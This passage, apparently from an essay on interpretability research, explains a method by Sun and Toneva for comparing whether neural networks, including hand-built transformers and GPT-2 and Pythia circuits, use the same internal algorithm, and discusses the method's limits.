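Sun and Toneva first tried this on transformers they had programmed by hand to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four programs sorted the list and two counted. Each had 100 variants, and all 600 networks were at least 96% accurate. The average score was 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, and 0.43 within the sorting group. The ATLAS experiments lacked this kind of check, in which networks give nearly the same answers by methods that the researchers know to be different.

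They then compared language models on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Earlier studies had found one circuit for this task in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. The average score was 0.13 between the two families, and 0.73 and 0.92 within them.

The tester has to supply a set of inputs, a measure of similarity and a list of components outside the circuit, but doesn't have to name an algorithm. All three choices affect the verdict. With a linear measure, the version of Network A that packs both counts into one number would look different from the ordinary version, because no linear map can recover both counts from that number. The list of components is the hardest to supply. For GPT-2 and Pythia it came from the earlier circuit studies, so other researchers had already done much of the interpretive work.

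The method also needs enough irrelevant components to alter. Network A has none, so its variants would be identical to it. The procedure counts a tie as a yes, so two exact copies of Network A would score 0. Exact ties are unlikely in trained networks, but a shortage of irrelevant components is a realistic problem. Sun and Toneva note that a search for the circuit that predicts ordinary text may mark the entire model as important.

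The Sokoban network would be a difficult case for this reason. The obvious channels to alter are the 37 that don't store the plan, but erasing their memory reduced the share of levels solved by about a tenth, so the variants might play differently. Even a high score between two Sokoban agents would show only that they work alike. A researcher would still have to examine the internal workings of one of them to find out whether they plan.
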